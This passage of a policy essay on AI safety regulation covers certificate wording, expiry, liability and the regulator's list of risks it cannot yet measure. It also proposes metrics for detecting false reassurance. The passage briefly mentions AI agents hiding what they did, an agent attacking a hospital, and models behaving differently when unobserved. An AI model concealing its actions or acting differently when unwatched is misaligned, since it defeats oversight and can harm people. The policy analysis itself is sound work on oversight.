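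Rinehart is right that a test of the model alone would miss much of the protection, so a safeguard mandate should test the whole product. But his point about materials is a reason to control them as well as testing safeguards, unless help from a model makes no difference to an attacker. The separate standard is also useful because an audit can miss a danger. By asking leading language models, he estimated that complying would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Even the highest estimate is only about a year and a half of one person's work. At $200 an hour, that work would cost about $560,000, or 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the final law's top tier.

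Supporters of affirmative safety share this worry but draw the opposite conclusion. If partial tests make an unsafe release look legitimate, they argue, developers should have to prove safety before releasing anything. The idea has support beyond safety campaigners. Koonin notes that senior economic advisers to the Trump administration have argued for releasing frontier models only after safety is demonstrated.

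Those who want proof first would have to show that the ready mandates make a stricter rule less likely. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are the best support for that claim so far, but they are indirect. If the mandates don't have that effect, there is little reason to leave weights unprotected while the larger argument continues. A legislature could reduce the conflict by stating that passing the ready tests doesn't entitle a developer to release a model.

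### Remedies

Regulators should list on each certificate what they didn't test. A certificate for weight security might read:

> On March 3, 2029, this developer met SL3 for the weights of the model named above. The regulator did not test protection against leading intelligence agencies. It has no accepted test of how the model behaves when unobserved and has reached no view on that behavior. This certificate expires on March 3, 2030, or when the developer makes a major change to the systems that hold the weights.

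Many people will see only the word "certificate", so the regulator should also avoid logos, overall grades and any suggestion that it has approved the developer. Before using the wording, it could show the exclusions to half of a group of purchasing managers, then ask the whole group to decide how much access to give the developer's agent. If both halves gave the same access, the exclusions wouldn't be working.

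Expiry dates on certificates limit how long people rely on outdated test results. Six months is a suitable term for safeguards and a year may be acceptable for weight security, but a new model or a major change should end the certificate early. The drawback is that retesting requires staff, and a regulator with too few testers would either delay releases or start renewing certificates without checking carefully.

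Passing a test shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. Developers can reasonably ask for certainty, and legislators sometimes offer a legal defence to persuade companies to join a voluntary scheme, but a compulsory test doesn't need that incentive. A court could still consider a pass as evidence about the risk the regulator tested. A developer that met SL3 could cite that in a case about a stolen model, but not in one about an agent that attacked a hospital. Protection for honest incident reports is a separate matter and worth keeping.

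The regulator should also publish a list of the risks it can't yet measure. For each one, it would explain what is missing, which researchers are working on it, and how many staff and how much computing each large developer devotes to it. These figures would make it harder for developers to move effort to the scored goals unnoticed. The legislature would have to hold a hearing on the list every year, and the regulator could remove a risk only after a test for it had qualified. Developers shouldn't write the list, because most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed covered only two to four areas of risk without explaining why.

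A list like this could turn into boilerplate that nobody reads. Keeping it short and ranked would help, as would requiring a report of what changed since last year. The remedies also don't fix a target that is too low. For that, legislators need to set the minimum above what the best developers already do, or raise it on a schedule.

### Telling reassurance from progress

A regulator could check its own test results for signs that the mandate has become a ceiling. Suppose several developers' safeguards hold out for about 150 hours before the mandate, and for just over 100 hours once 100 becomes the pass mark. That would be strong evidence that the developers were doing only what the law required. Testers would miss this drop if they always stopped at 100 hours, so they should test some models for longer.

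The regulator could check whether people read too much into the certificates by tracking how much freedom customers give AI agents and asking those who expand it why. If many cite a weight-security certificate as a reason to let an agent work unsupervised, they are treating it as evidence of alignment.

The most important measure is the rate, per million hours of agent work, of incidents that no test covers, such as agents hiding what they did. The regulator would need to adjust it for how many staged incidents each developer detects. Progress would be real if theft and misuse became harder, the rate of these incidents did not rise, and developers kept spending on the unmeasured risks. If the compulsory scores improved while that spending fell and these incidents became more common, the reassurance would probably be false.

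The cause could still be unclear, because newer models might cause more incidents regardless of the law. The numbers may also be small: with the same amount of agent work, a rise from 20 to 30 incidents in a year at one developer could easily be chance, whereas a rise from 100 to 150 across five developers very probably wouldn't be. Regulators should therefore pool developers' figures and start collecting them in 2027, before the first deadlines, to have a baseline.
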